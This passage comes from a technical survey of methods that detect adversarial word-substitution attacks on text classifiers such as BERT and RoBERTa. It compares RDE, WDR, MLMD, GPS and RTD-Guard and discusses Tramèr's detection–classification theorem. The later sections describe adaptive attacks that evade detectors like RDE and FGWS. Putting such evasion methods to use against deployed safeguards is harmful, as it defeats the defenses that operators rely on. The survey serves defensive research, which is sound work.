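| AG-News, RDE | 92.3 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| AG-News, CASN | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Bao and colleagues call CASN "nearly-perfect", and it appears to solve the problem of short texts except against TF-adjusted. Such good results warrant some caution. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, BAE failed on 86% of AG-News items, and some failed attempts are almost identical to clean texts. No detector can separate identical texts, so an AUC of 99.9% over all attempts is possible only if even the smallest changes clearly alter the representation. The detector could also be picking up some other difference between the two groups, such as how the attack software processes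 text. Running unaltered texts through the same software would be a simple way to check this.

Moving a text towards the clean data rarely restores its meaning. On SST-2, the classifier labelled 4.8% of the altered reviews correctly before noise removal and 8.0% after 90 steps. On IMDB, this rose from 20.8% to 39.3%. Accuracy on clean texts stayed the same or rose slightly. How much a text moves is thus a much better signal than its final label, and CASN could not replace a method that repairs texts.

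CASN is also slow. Training on IMDB takes about three hours on a high-end graphics processor, and scoring 3,000 texts takes an hour, or 1.2 seconds each. Zhu and colleagues timed RDE at about 0.03 seconds per news item on cheaper hardware.

A trained network also works poorly on unfamiliar subjects. A CASN trained on IMDB had an AUC of 94% to 98% against three of the attacks on SST-2, which also consists of film reviews, but on AG-News its AUC ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 75%. An operator would have to train a new network for each kind of text, whereas refitting RDE takes less than a minute.

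## Detectors that measure how a text responds to small changes, 2022–2026

RDE, LAROUSSE and the neighbour-based detectors score a text by where its representation lies among those of the training texts. Other detectors change the text slightly and measure how the classifier responds. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) call these two approaches distribution-based and perturbation-based detection in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*. Before 2022, FGWS and the voting detector already used the second approach, replacing words with synonyms. Later detectors hide words, shift their embeddings or replace them using a language model, and some measure the response inside the network instead of in its output.

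### Why altered texts are fragile

Zheng and colleagues expect altered texts to respond more strongly to small changes than ordinary texts do, partly because attacks tend to stop just past the boundary between classes. They add that training lowers the classifier's loss on ordinary texts, which tends to move those texts away from the boundary.

The effect is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores that the softmax converts into probabilities. With two labels, a lead of $d$ for one logit over the other gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The altered film review, with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", had a 56.3% probability of being negative, a lead of only 0.25. The original had a 99.9% probability of being positive, a lead of 6.9. A disturbance that cuts the lead by 1 reverses the label of the altered review but only lowers the original's probability of being positive to 99.7%.

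This explanation is incomplete, because an altered text can be fragile even when the classifier is confident. A detector that flagged only the texts the classifier is unsure about would miss such cases. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a scathing film review, and the classifier then labelled it positive. The table shows the lead of the predicted label when one word is hidden.

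| Hidden word | Original review, labelled negative | Altered review, labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

A lead of 4.02 corresponds to a probability of about 98%, so the prediction for this review did not look uncertain. Hiding either substitute still reversed the label. Hiding "absolutely", which the attack had not changed, also removed most of the lead, although hiding it in the original review made almost no difference.

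### Four detectors from 2022 and 2023

The numbers in the table are the scores that Mosca and colleagues use in their detector, WDR (word-level differential reaction). If $y^*$ is the predicted label and $f(x\setminus x_i)$ are the logits when an unknown-word token replaces word $x_i$, the score of that word is

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = f(x\setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y\neq y^*} f(x\setminus x_i)_y.$$

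WDR computes this for every word, sorts the scores and passes them to a set of decision trees trained on clean and altered texts. After training only on IMDB reviews altered by PWWS, it had an F1 score of 92.1% on such reviews, 88.0% on reviews altered by BAE, and 93.1% on news items altered by PWWS. FGWS scored 65.6% on the reviews altered by BAE.

WDR did much worse on one-sentence film reviews, with F1 scores between 68% and 76%. Mosca and colleagues explain that the label of a short review may depend on one or two words even when nobody has altered the review, so hiding one of them can change a clean review's label too. WDR also has to run the classifier once for every word.

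*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduces UAPAD, which avoids these repeated runs by adding the same vector $\delta$, at half strength, to every text's word embeddings. It flags a text if its label changes. UAPAD computes $\delta$ in advance by searching for a shift that pushes most texts towards the same label. This requires the classifier's weights but not its training data, which some companies keep private when they release a model. Instead, UAPAD starts from unrelated texts and adjusts their embeddings until the classifier is at least 85% confident about them.

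Against three word-substitution attacks, UAPAD's accuracy was 94% to 96% on AG-News and 81% to 87% on SST-2 and IMDB. Gao and colleagues suggest that AG-News's four labels give a better estimate of $\delta$. A simpler explanation may be that, if $\delta$ pushes texts towards "negative", it is unlikely to change the label of a favourable review that an attack has already caused the model to label negative. With only two labels, this could affect many of the altered texts. Including failed attacks lowered the results, for example from 94.4% to 86.3% for PWWS on AG-News.

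Zheng and colleagues look for the worst disturbance of each text instead of using the same one for all. If $x_0$ is the text's sequence of embeddings and $y^*$ its predicted label, their score is the highest loss within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x_0) = \max_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\,y^*\big)$$

This is the inner step of adversarial training, applied to an incoming text with the predicted label in place of the true one. A high value means that the loss rises steeply around the text, a property called sharpness. The search needs several gradient steps, and a fixed number gets closer to the maximum for some texts than for others. The method therefore adapts the step size until all texts converge to about the same degree. Without this adjustment, the AUC against BERT-Attack on SST-2 fell from 95.4% to 81.1%.

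Sharpness did well on short reviews, where RDE is weak. On SST-2, its AUC was 92% to 95% against PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, compared with 80% to 86% for RDE. When each detector caught 95% of these attacks, sharpness flagged 16% to 32% of clean reviews and RDE flagged 34% to 49%.

Neither method did well against TF-adjusted on short texts. On AG-News, sharpness had an AUC of 72.8% and RDE had 67.0%. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, RDE had an AUC of 95.4% against the same attack on the same dataset, also with BERT as the victim model. The difference may come from failed attacks, which RDE often misses on this dataset. Zheng and colleagues say they tested successful attacks and used 2,000 adversarial texts per test set. But TF-adjusted succeeds only about 5% of the time, so the 7,600 test items would give about 380 successes, and their set may contain many failed attempts.

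*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents the fourth method, MLMD. It hides each word in turn, uses the language model RoBERTa to generate three replacements that fit, and classifies all the resulting texts. The score is the share of these texts that keep the original label. A clean text should keep its label almost every time, because RoBERTa fills the gap with ordinary words.

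MLMD needs only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues gave a trained detector the probabilities as well, the results hardly improved. On SST-2 with a BERT victim, MLMD's accuracy was 90.1% against TextFooler and 83.7% against PWWS, compared with 79.0% and 78.7% for WDR. On AG-News, leaving the words hidden instead of filling the gaps lowered accuracy by about one to five percentage points in most tests. MLMD runs the classifier three times per word, or about 480 times for an IMDB review of median length.

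### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

WDR and MLMD observe only the classifier's output. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), by Tuck and Verma, instead measures how far the text's representation moves when a word disappears. It works as follows:

1. Average the last layer's vectors over all the tokens of the text, leaving out special markers. Call the average $e$.
2. Rank the words by importance. For each word, compute the gradient of the loss for the predicted label with respect to the word's embedding. A longer gradient means a more important word.
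3. Mask the 20 most important words one at a time, and compute the average vector $\tilde e_k$ of the text without word $k$.
4. Measure the change in direction as a cosine distance:

$$s_k = 1-\frac{e\cdot\tilde e_k}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\tilde e_k\rVert}$$

5. Write down two numbers for each word in the text, its shift $s_k$ and its importance, with zeros for words outside the top 20.
6. Pass this sequence, in the original word order, to a small recurrent network that reads it in both directions and decides whether the text is adversarial.

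Every word contributes directly to the average in step 1, whereas most earlier text detectors use the vector for the classification marker. The recurrent network in step 6 has about 257,000 parameters. GPS depends on known attacks more than RDE does because this network learns from labelled examples of clean and altered texts.

Tuck and Verma tested it in 18 settings, combining three datasets (IMDB, AG-News and Yelp), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two victim models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a larger transformer that handles the content and position of words separately). They used only successful attacks. The table shows the average shift for four ways of choosing the 20 words. Two of the alternatives use attention, the weights that determine how much each word influences the others.

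| Choice of words | Clean texts | Adversarial texts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Attention and gradients | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

A cosine distance of 0.014 corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees, and 0.028 to about 14 degrees. These distances are averages, and in one of the nine experiments, adversarial texts were no more sensitive than clean ones.

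### Masking random words

The last row of this table is the most informative, because the ratio barely changes when words are chosen at random. Tuck and Verma write that altered words are unusually sensitive compared with naturally important words. But if the sensitivity belonged mainly to the altered words, a random choice should weaken the effect, since it misses many of them. An attack therefore seems to make the whole representation less stable, including its response to losing words that the attacker left alone. The review in which hiding "absolutely" removed most of the classifier's lead fits this explanation.

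The averages are inconclusive because 20 random words are a large share of a short text. They make up almost half of a median-length news item, so they probably include several altered words. They make up about an eighth of an IMDB review. Separate ratios for IMDB, or for altered and unaltered words within the same text, would be better evidence.

The choice of words still matters a lot for detection. The next table gives accuracy (%), averaged over the three datasets and two victim models. TextShield is an earlier detector that feeds several gradient-based measures of word importance into recurrent networks. Tuck and Verma rebuilt it because its code was unavailable.

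| Detector | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | All 18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, random words | 71.0 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| GPS, gradients | 83.2 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 88.5 |
| TextShield | 81.0 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| Sharpness | 85.1 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 85.7 |

With random words, GPS loses 11 percentage points, even though the average shifts differ between clean and adversarial texts by almost the same factor. One explanation is that gradients locate the altered words and the recurrent network detects the pattern around them. Against BERT-Attack, word-selection methods that ranked the altered words higher also tended to give more accurate detection, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.52 for TextFooler, and there was none for DeepWordBug. On misspelled IMDB reviews, random words were enough for about 93% accuracy.

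The gradients may also help independently of masking, because the network in step 5 receives the importance scores as well as the shifts. When Tuck and Verma choose the words at random, they set all 20 importance scores to 1, so the network loses this information too. TextShield reached 84.2% using gradient-based measures without shifts in the representation, which suggests that gradients alone could account for much of GPS's accuracy. The two detectors differ in other ways, so a fairer test would run GPS with the importance scores but without the shifts.

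### Where GPS fails

Tuck and Verma summarise the accuracy of GPS as over 85%. Its average accuracy is above that figure, as are its results in 13 of the 18 settings, but the other five settings all involve BERT-Attack. Its highest and lowest accuracies were both on IMDB with DeBERTa: 96.8% against DeepWordBug and 75.5% against BERT-Attack. Sharpness scored 79.7% in the latter setting and was also more accurate than GPS on average against BERT-Attack.

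BERT-Attack chooses words that fit their context, so masking one of them may disturb the text less than masking an odd synonym. A detector that measures this disturbance, like one based on rare words, can therefore depend on the attack choosing words that fit poorly.

GPS transfers well to new datasets. It had an F1 score of 87.8% on IMDB after training on Yelp, and 85.5% on Yelp after training on IMDB. It transfers less reliably between attacks. The table shows F1 scores (%) on Yelp and IMDB together.

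| Training attack | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack | Tested on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.4 | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 87.5 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| DeepWordBug | 87.5 | 64.9 | 94.3 |

If half of the test texts were adversarial, as in the training data, flagging every text would give a precision of 50%, a TPR of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. The detector that had seen only misspellings scored 64.9% against BERT-Attack, so by this measure it was worse than flagging every text. TextShield's F1 score fell less, to 72.9%.

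Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to DeepWordBug being a weaker attack. The same detector scored 87.5% against TextFooler, which also uses real words, so the difference between misspellings and real words can't fully explain the drop. TextFooler's substitutes often fit badly, as misspellings do. Training on BERT-Attack gave at least 84% against all three attacks, so an operator who wants to use GPS should presumably include the subtlest available attack in the training data.

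GPS can work with fewer than 20 words. With five, it kept over 98% of the F1 score it had with 50. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of words it uses, so using fewer makes it much faster on long texts.

### RTD-Guard

GPS needs the victim classifier's gradients and last-layer vectors. RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, finds suspicious words with a separate model and needs only the victim classifier's probabilities.

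The separate model comes from ELECTRA, a language model that learns by replaced token detection (RTD). During ELECTRA's training, a generator hides about 15% of the words in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out which words are original and which are replacements. Zhu and colleagues noticed that this is close to the problem of finding an attacker's substitutes. They use the discriminator as it is, without training it on attacks:

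1. Let the discriminator estimate, for every token, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Run the victim classifier on the original text and on the masked one. If $c$ is the label of the original text, $x$ the original and $x^m$ the masked version, compute

$$S = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2.$$

4. Flag the text if $S$ is above 0.09, which means that the probability has changed by more than 0.3.

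In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a probability of 0.54. After masking, the probability of science and technology was 0.96, so the probability of world news was at most 0.04. This is a drop of at least 0.50, which gives a score of at least 0.25.

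RTD-Guard does not have to mask every altered word. In a sports item with eleven substituted words, including "experiments" for "trial" and "Domingos" for "Wednesday", it masked five of them, and the probability of the correct label rose to 98%.

RTD-Guard has the same two stages as FGWS, but the discriminator evaluates each word in context rather than by its rarity, so it can also flag a common word in the wrong place. This should help most against BAE, whose substitutes come from a language model much like ELECTRA's generator. The results are consistent with this. The table gives the percentage of adversarial texts caught at a 10% false positive rate, with BERT as the victim model.

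| | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, RDE | 95.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 92.2 |
| AG-News, WDR | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| AG-News, RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 |
| IMDB, RDE | 96.6 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| IMDB, WDR | 97.6 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| IMDB, RTD-Guard | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Yelp, RDE | 95.8 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| Yelp, WDR | 98.2 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 100 |
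| Yelp, RTD-Guard | 99.1 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 100 |

The AUC figures are closer together. Against TextFooler on AG-News, RTD-Guard scores 98.4% and RDE scores 97.1%. But the gap can be large at a fixed false positive rate. RDE missed 10.4% of the BAE attacks on AG-News, while RTD-Guard missed 1.9%. The exception is TF-adjusted on IMDB, where RDE also has the higher AUC, at 98.0% against 96.5%.

RTD-Guard was also faster, taking 35 seconds to check 2,444 news items, compared with 64 for RDE and 384 for WDR. The two runs of the classifier took about half of that time, and the discriminator took the other half. The discriminator has 335 million parameters, about three times as many as BERT-base. Using one with 14 million parameters cut the time to 29 seconds, but RTD-Guard then caught only 90.9% of the BAE attacks on AG-News, hardly more than RDE.

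Zhu and colleagues also explain why RTD-Guard, unlike GPS, does not choose words by their gradients. They compared it with GradMask, which masks the words with the largest gradients and measures the change in confidence. In a clean review, those words are likely to be the adjectives expressing the opinion, so masking several at once removes the meaning and causes a false alarm. In clean texts, RTD-Guard's discriminator tends to pick out names and other unexpected words, which the classifier usually doesn't need. When Zhu and colleagues masked more words, GradMask raised more false alarms, while RTD-Guard's results stayed the same or improved. GPS partly avoids this problem by masking one word at a time and using a trained network to interpret the results.

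RTD-Guard's AUC on AG-News was about the same whether it masked the words it had found, deleted them, or replaced them using a language model. Replacing words this way probably helped MLMD more than RTD-Guard because MLMD disturbs every word, including the important words of clean texts.

Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard on the cases where it seems most likely to perform poorly. They left out SST-2, where masking five tokens could hide almost a third of a review and might change the label of a clean one. They also tested only attacks on whole words because, they argue, a spell-checker can often correct misspellings. The discriminator works only in the language it was trained on.

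### What access to representations still offers

The table compares what the detectors need. The last column is for a news item of 44 words.

| Detector | Access to the classifier | Examples of attacks | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | Last-layer vector | None | 1 |
| WDR | Logits | For training | About 45 |
| UAPAD | Word embeddings, and gradients in advance | None | 2 |
| Sharpness | Gradients | For settings and threshold | Several, with gradients |
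| MLMD | Labels | For the threshold | About 130 |
| GPS | Last-layer vectors and gradients | For training | About 21 |
| RTD-Guard | Probabilities | None | 2, plus one of the discriminator |

For word substitutions in texts of at least moderate length, access to the classifier's representations no longer seems to improve accuracy. WDR and RTD-Guard, which use only the classifier's output, each caught more attacks than RDE in 11 of the 12 tests. Access doesn't save time either, at least compared with RTD-Guard. RDE runs the classifier only once, but comparing the text with thousands of training texts takes longer than RTD-Guard's extra runs.

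RTD-Guard still relies on learned representations, but it takes them from ELECTRA's discriminator, which the attack did not target, instead of from the victim model. Liu and colleagues' IMDB test, in which RoBERTa resisted the word attack on BERT, had already suggested that a second model could be useful.

Short texts are a better argument for giving detectors access to the model's embeddings, because hiding a word changes a 16-word review drastically, while a change to the embeddings can be arbitrarily small. On SST-2, Sharpness had an accuracy of 85.4% against PWWS and 87.0% against TextFooler, well above WDR's results in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But MLMD, using only the model's labels, came close to Sharpness's accuracy against PWWS and exceeded it against TextFooler, perhaps because a review with one word replaced is still a complete review. The test sets differed, so this comparison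 is rough.

Detecting misspellings doesn't require access to the model's internals either. MLMD detected those made by the DeepWordBug attack with an accuracy of 93.8% on AG-News and 93.4% on IMDB, about the same as GPS's average against that attack.

When an attacker rewords a text completely, there are no individual substitutes to find, so masking a few words may not restore the label. Liu and colleagues' distance-based MDRE did well on machine-translated IMDB reviews. The experiments described here did not test any of the six reaction detectors on completely reworded text, so this is the clearest case in which the position of a representation might reveal something that small disturbances do not.

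Two other detectors from 2025 also use the importance of individual words. According to Tuck and Verma, TextDefense measures how much the importance scores within a text vary, and a method by Alhazmi and colleagues uses signals from techniques that explain a classifier's decisions. Tuck and Verma did not test either detector. Zhu and colleagues did not include GPS in their comparison, so it is unknown whether GPS or RTD-Guard is more accurate.

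## Attackers who know of the detector, and the cost of false alarms

Published detection rates for text mostly come from static attacks and from test sets in which about half of the texts are adversarial. In practice, an attacker may know about the detector, which would lower the share of attacks it catches. Nearly all the texts a classifier receives may also be clean, which would lower the share of the detector's alarms that are justified.

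### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is closer in difficulty to correct classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input and need not identify the right label.

Treat a classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which either labels an input or rejects it. On a clean input $x$, the system is robust at distance $e$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within distance $e$ of $x$, either gives the same label or rejects. From $f$ one can build a second classifier $g$ that always gives a label:

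1. Run $f$ on the input $\hat x$. If $f$ gives a label, return it.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, search the inputs within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return its label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into $\hat x$, and the change is no larger than $e/2$. If $f$ labels $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $e$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot fail, because $x$ itself is within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts $x$. The search may come across some other input $x'$ first, but that input satisfies

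$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\tfrac{e}{2}+\tfrac{e}{2}=e,$$

so the label that $f$ gives it is also correct. A detector that is robust at distance $e$ therefore yields a classifier that is robust at distance $e/2$ on the same inputs.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111, a receiver can detect up to four flipped digits, because it takes five to turn one message into the other. The receiver can correct up to two flipped digits by choosing the nearer message.

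The classifier $g$ is far too slow to use, because step 2 searches a whole region of inputs, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a neural network. But $g$ needs no more training data than $f$. Tramèr considers this the important point, since the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits the robustness of image classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $e/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $e$ by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within $e/2$ of it. An attacker who changes $x$ into $\hat x$, a change of size $e$, could get past this detector only if the classifier gave every input within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ the wrong label. That can't happen, because the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$ is also within $e/2$ of $x$, where the classifier labels every input correctly. However,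 the detector also rejects clean inputs near a boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs is only as high as the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr found correctly classified 39% of images under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector achieved 37% under changes twice as large.

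Researchers often claim much more for detectors without guarantees. Tramèr added up each detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. This gives the share of images the system should handle correctly if the tested attacks were the worst possible. For 12 of 14 published image detectors, the implied classifier would have been far more robust than any known one. The table shows the three detectors whose methods were later applied to text.

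| Detector | Images | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best known classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density plus uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |

The tested attacks were probably not the strongest possible. The alternative, that these detectors were an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, is much less likely because adaptive attacks have defeated many image detectors.

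### The theorem applied to text

The proof needs the distance from $x$ to $\hat x$ to equal the distance from $\hat x$ to $x$, or the search might not reach $x$. The distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which ensures that two changes of size $e/2$ never add up to more than $e$. Tramèr notes that the theorem does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality.

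For texts of equal length, the number of differing words has both properties, so the theorem holds. But it is of little use, because changing a single word can change the correct label. "A good film" and "a bad film" are both clean texts and differ by one word, so a detector that accepts and correctly labels both is not robust to arbitrary one-word changes. The same problem arises with images if the permitted change is too large. Tramèr cites a detector tested on changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

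Attacks on text therefore restrict the substitutes for each word, but the substitute relation need not be symmetric or transitive. Wang, Xiong and He, for example, combine WordNet synonyms with at most six of a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Nearest neighbours need not be mutual. If three words lie at positions 0, 3 and 4 on a line, the first word's nearest neighbour is the second, but the second's is the third. Synonyms of synonyms can also drift in meaning, as from "smart" to "sharp" to "harsh".

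The lack of symmetry is easy to fix, because in step 2 $g$ can search the texts that an attacker could have turned into $\hat x$, which always include $x$. The lack of transitivity is harder to fix. If $x$ contains "smart" and $\hat x$ contains "sharp", the search may find a text with "harsh", since "sharp" could also have replaced "harsh". The detector would have to reject this text or give it the label of the "smart" version, although "harsh" is not a permitted substitute for "smart" and may reverse the opinion. A text detector could therefore catch every permitted attack and still not yield a robust classifier.

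The theorem does apply when words form groups of fully interchangeable synonyms. In that case, a detector that is robust to ten substitutions gives a classifier that is robust to five. The theorem also applies when the only limit on the attack is the angle between two sentence vectors, because angles obey the triangle inequality. A detector that is robust at 30 degrees then gives a classifier that is robust at 15. However, no detector can be robust at 30 degrees around two clean texts that have different labels and are less than 30 degrees apart.

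Tramèr's theorem does not prove that adversarial text is as hard to detect as to classify, but other theoretical work gives little reason to think that detection is much easier. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) gives a learning guarantee for classifiers that may reject inputs, but the guarantee still requires a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the complexity of the set of classifiers. That number is an upper bound, so fewer examples might be enough.

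*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) places no distance limit on the attacker's inputs but limits the resources of both attacker and defender. Under its definitions, detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent defenses for classification. Detection can be harder for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as generating text. The paper constructs one such task where detection is impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions, even though correct answers are possible.

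In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a later version of the same paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) explain that disagreement between two classifiers about a label is evidence of a problem, because at least one must be wrong, whereas two different pieces of generated text can both be right. The paper's results concern the rate of alarms over a batch of inputs, so they do not show how well a detector can judge a single text.

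Tramèr's sum is a useful rough check for text. With BERT on IMDB, RDE has a false positive rate of 10% and misses 3.4% of TextFooler's successful attacks, and the classifier mislabels 8.1% of clean reviews. If no attack within TextFooler's limits did better, the system would handle at least 78.5% of reviews correctly. BERT trained with the adversarial method FreeLB++ had an accuracy of 45.3% under TextFooler. This gap is a good reason to test RDE against attacks designed to evade it, though it doesn't prove an error, because the attack's limits differed between the two experiments and the theorem would guarantee robustness only at half the distance.

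### Adaptive tests of RDE

Yoo and colleagues ran such a test on IMDB. They assumed an attacker who knows that RDE relies on the classifier's representations but cannot see the model's weights. Ordinary attacks stop at the boundary between classes, where RDE detects texts easily, so they strengthened the attacks by pushing each text further into the wrong class. The table shows AUC (%) for the ordinary attack, then the stronger one.

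| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9 → 79.0 | 78.4 → 84.4 | 71.7 → 73.7 | 76.1 → 81.7 |
| FGWS | 87.1 → 87.9 | 88.0 → 90.5 | 90.8 → 92.2 | 93.6 → 95.3 |
| Plain Gaussian | 94.5 → 93.0 | 94.0 → 90.4 | 92.4 → 90.7 | 93.3 → 90.1 |
| RDE | 97.7 → 94.7 | 98.6 → 92.9 | 95.2 → 92.4 | 97.2 → 92.0 |

(The paper gives RDE's drop against TextFooler on RoBERTa as 5.0 points, but its AUC figures differ by 5.7.)

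RDE lost 3 to 6 points, while perplexity and FGWS gained because a stronger attack has to change more words. Against PWWS, FGWS was ahead of RDE on RoBERTa and almost level with it on BERT. The attacker needed little extra effort. On RoBERTa, TextFooler's average number of queries per review rose from 625 to 786.

Yoo and colleagues report only AUC for these attacks. It stays above 92%, but it is unclear how many of the attacks RDE would catch at a false positive rate of 10%. Results for ordinary attacks suggest that the detection rate could drop considerably. On BERT, RDE's AUC was 2.5 points lower for PWWS than for TextFooler (95.2% against 97.7%), while its detection rate was 8.8 points lower (87.8% against 96.6%).

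As a countermeasure, they also briefly retrained the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about 80 adversarial reviews from the ordinary attacks. This should move such texts away from the classes and back towards the boundary, where RDE can detect them. Five small updates were enough, and RoBERTa's accuracy on clean reviews barely changed (from 95.1% to 95.2%). Against the stronger TextFooler attack, RDE's AUC rose from 94.7% to 95.6% on BERT and from 92.9% to 94.5% on RoBERTa, which recovered less than a third of the loss. Against PWWS, the retraining recovered about half or more.

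The retraining loses two of RDE's advantages, since it changes the classifier and needs examples of attacks. Examples of ordinary attacks are enough, which is useful because an operator will have seen those before the stronger attack. The experiment does not test an attacker who adapts to the retrained classifier.

Yoo and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access to the model can easily evade RDE, but they argue that the altered text would be conspicuous. To approximate such an attacker, they pushed texts still further into the wrong class. The altered reviews had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, so people or another kind of detector might notice them. But this attack did not target RDE's score directly, and an attacker who did might not have to damage the text as much.

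A defender could combine RDE with FGWS or perplexity, since those detectors did better when RDE did worse. But they improved because the attacks were not designed to evade them. When attacks could query FGWS in Wang, Xiong and He's experiment, it lost most of its usefulness. An attacker who knows about both parts of a combined detector would have to evade both at once, which should be harder, but these experiments do not show how much harder.

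### Scores without a gradient

Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE, their depth-based detector, resists gradient-based attacks because its score has no useful gradient. This is true in a narrow sense, but such resistance offers little security for text.

Most attacks on text do not use gradients. Colombo and colleagues' benchmark consists largely of black-box searches, which try changes and keep the ones that work. A detector's lack of gradients does not hinder such attacks.

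The depth score is non-differentiable, but small changes in a text's position still lead to small changes in its score. The score is an average over 10,000 splits, so it changes by less than 0.0001 when a text crosses one cut-off.

FGWS also has no gradient to follow, but this did not protect it from attacks that could query it. The voting detector resisted the attacks much better in the same experiment, which Wang, Xiong and He attribute to its random substitutions. LAROUSSE's splits are also random, but it draws them once and keeps them, so the same text always gets the same score.

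Carlini and others showed in 2018 that image defences which only hide gradients can give a false sense of security. LAROUSSE might still resist an informed attacker, especially one who can't see the classifier's last layer or the detector's scores. But Colombo and colleagues tested it only on static attacks, so there is no direct evidence either way.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

RDE's detection rate of 96.6% at a false positive rate of 10% comes from a test set with about as many adversarial reviews as clean ones. Suppose instead that a site receives 100,000 texts and 1% of them are adversarial. The detector catches 966 of the 1,000 adversarial texts. It also flags 10% of the 99,000 clean ones, which is 9,900 false alarms. Only

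$$\frac{966}{966+9{,}900}\approx 9\%$$

of the alarms are real. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each flagged text, checking them all takes about 90 hours. The F1 score, which is 93.5% on a balanced test set, falls to 16%.

For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag at most 966 of the 99,000 clean texts, a false positive rate of just under 1%. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of adversarial texts.

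| Adversarial share | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | FPR needed for half to be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,660 | 9,000 | 52% | 10.7% |
| 1% | 966 | 9,900 | 9% | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 9,990 | 1% | 0.10% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes the detector still catches 96.6% of attacks at the lower false positive rate, but with the stricter threshold needed to reach that rate, the detector would also miss more attacks. In the middle row, if the detection rate fell to 80%, the false positive rate would have to be 0.81%.

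Yoo and colleagues do not report detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, but they expect later work to adopt a stricter standard than 10%. Their test sets would be barely large enough to measure detection at 1%. For IMDB and AG-News, they used at most about 2,000 adversarial texts and a similar number of clean ones, so a 1% false positive rate means flagging about 20 clean texts, and a 0.1% rate means flagging about two.

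LAROUSSE would do worse than RDE's best result in this example. With BERT, it flags 32% of clean texts on average when it catches 90% of attacks, so about 3% of its alarms would be real. With RoBERTa, it misjudged an average of 17.9% of the texts in balanced test sets, even at the threshold with the fewest errors. Colombo and colleagues point out that this is higher than the classifiers' own error rate, which was below 10%.

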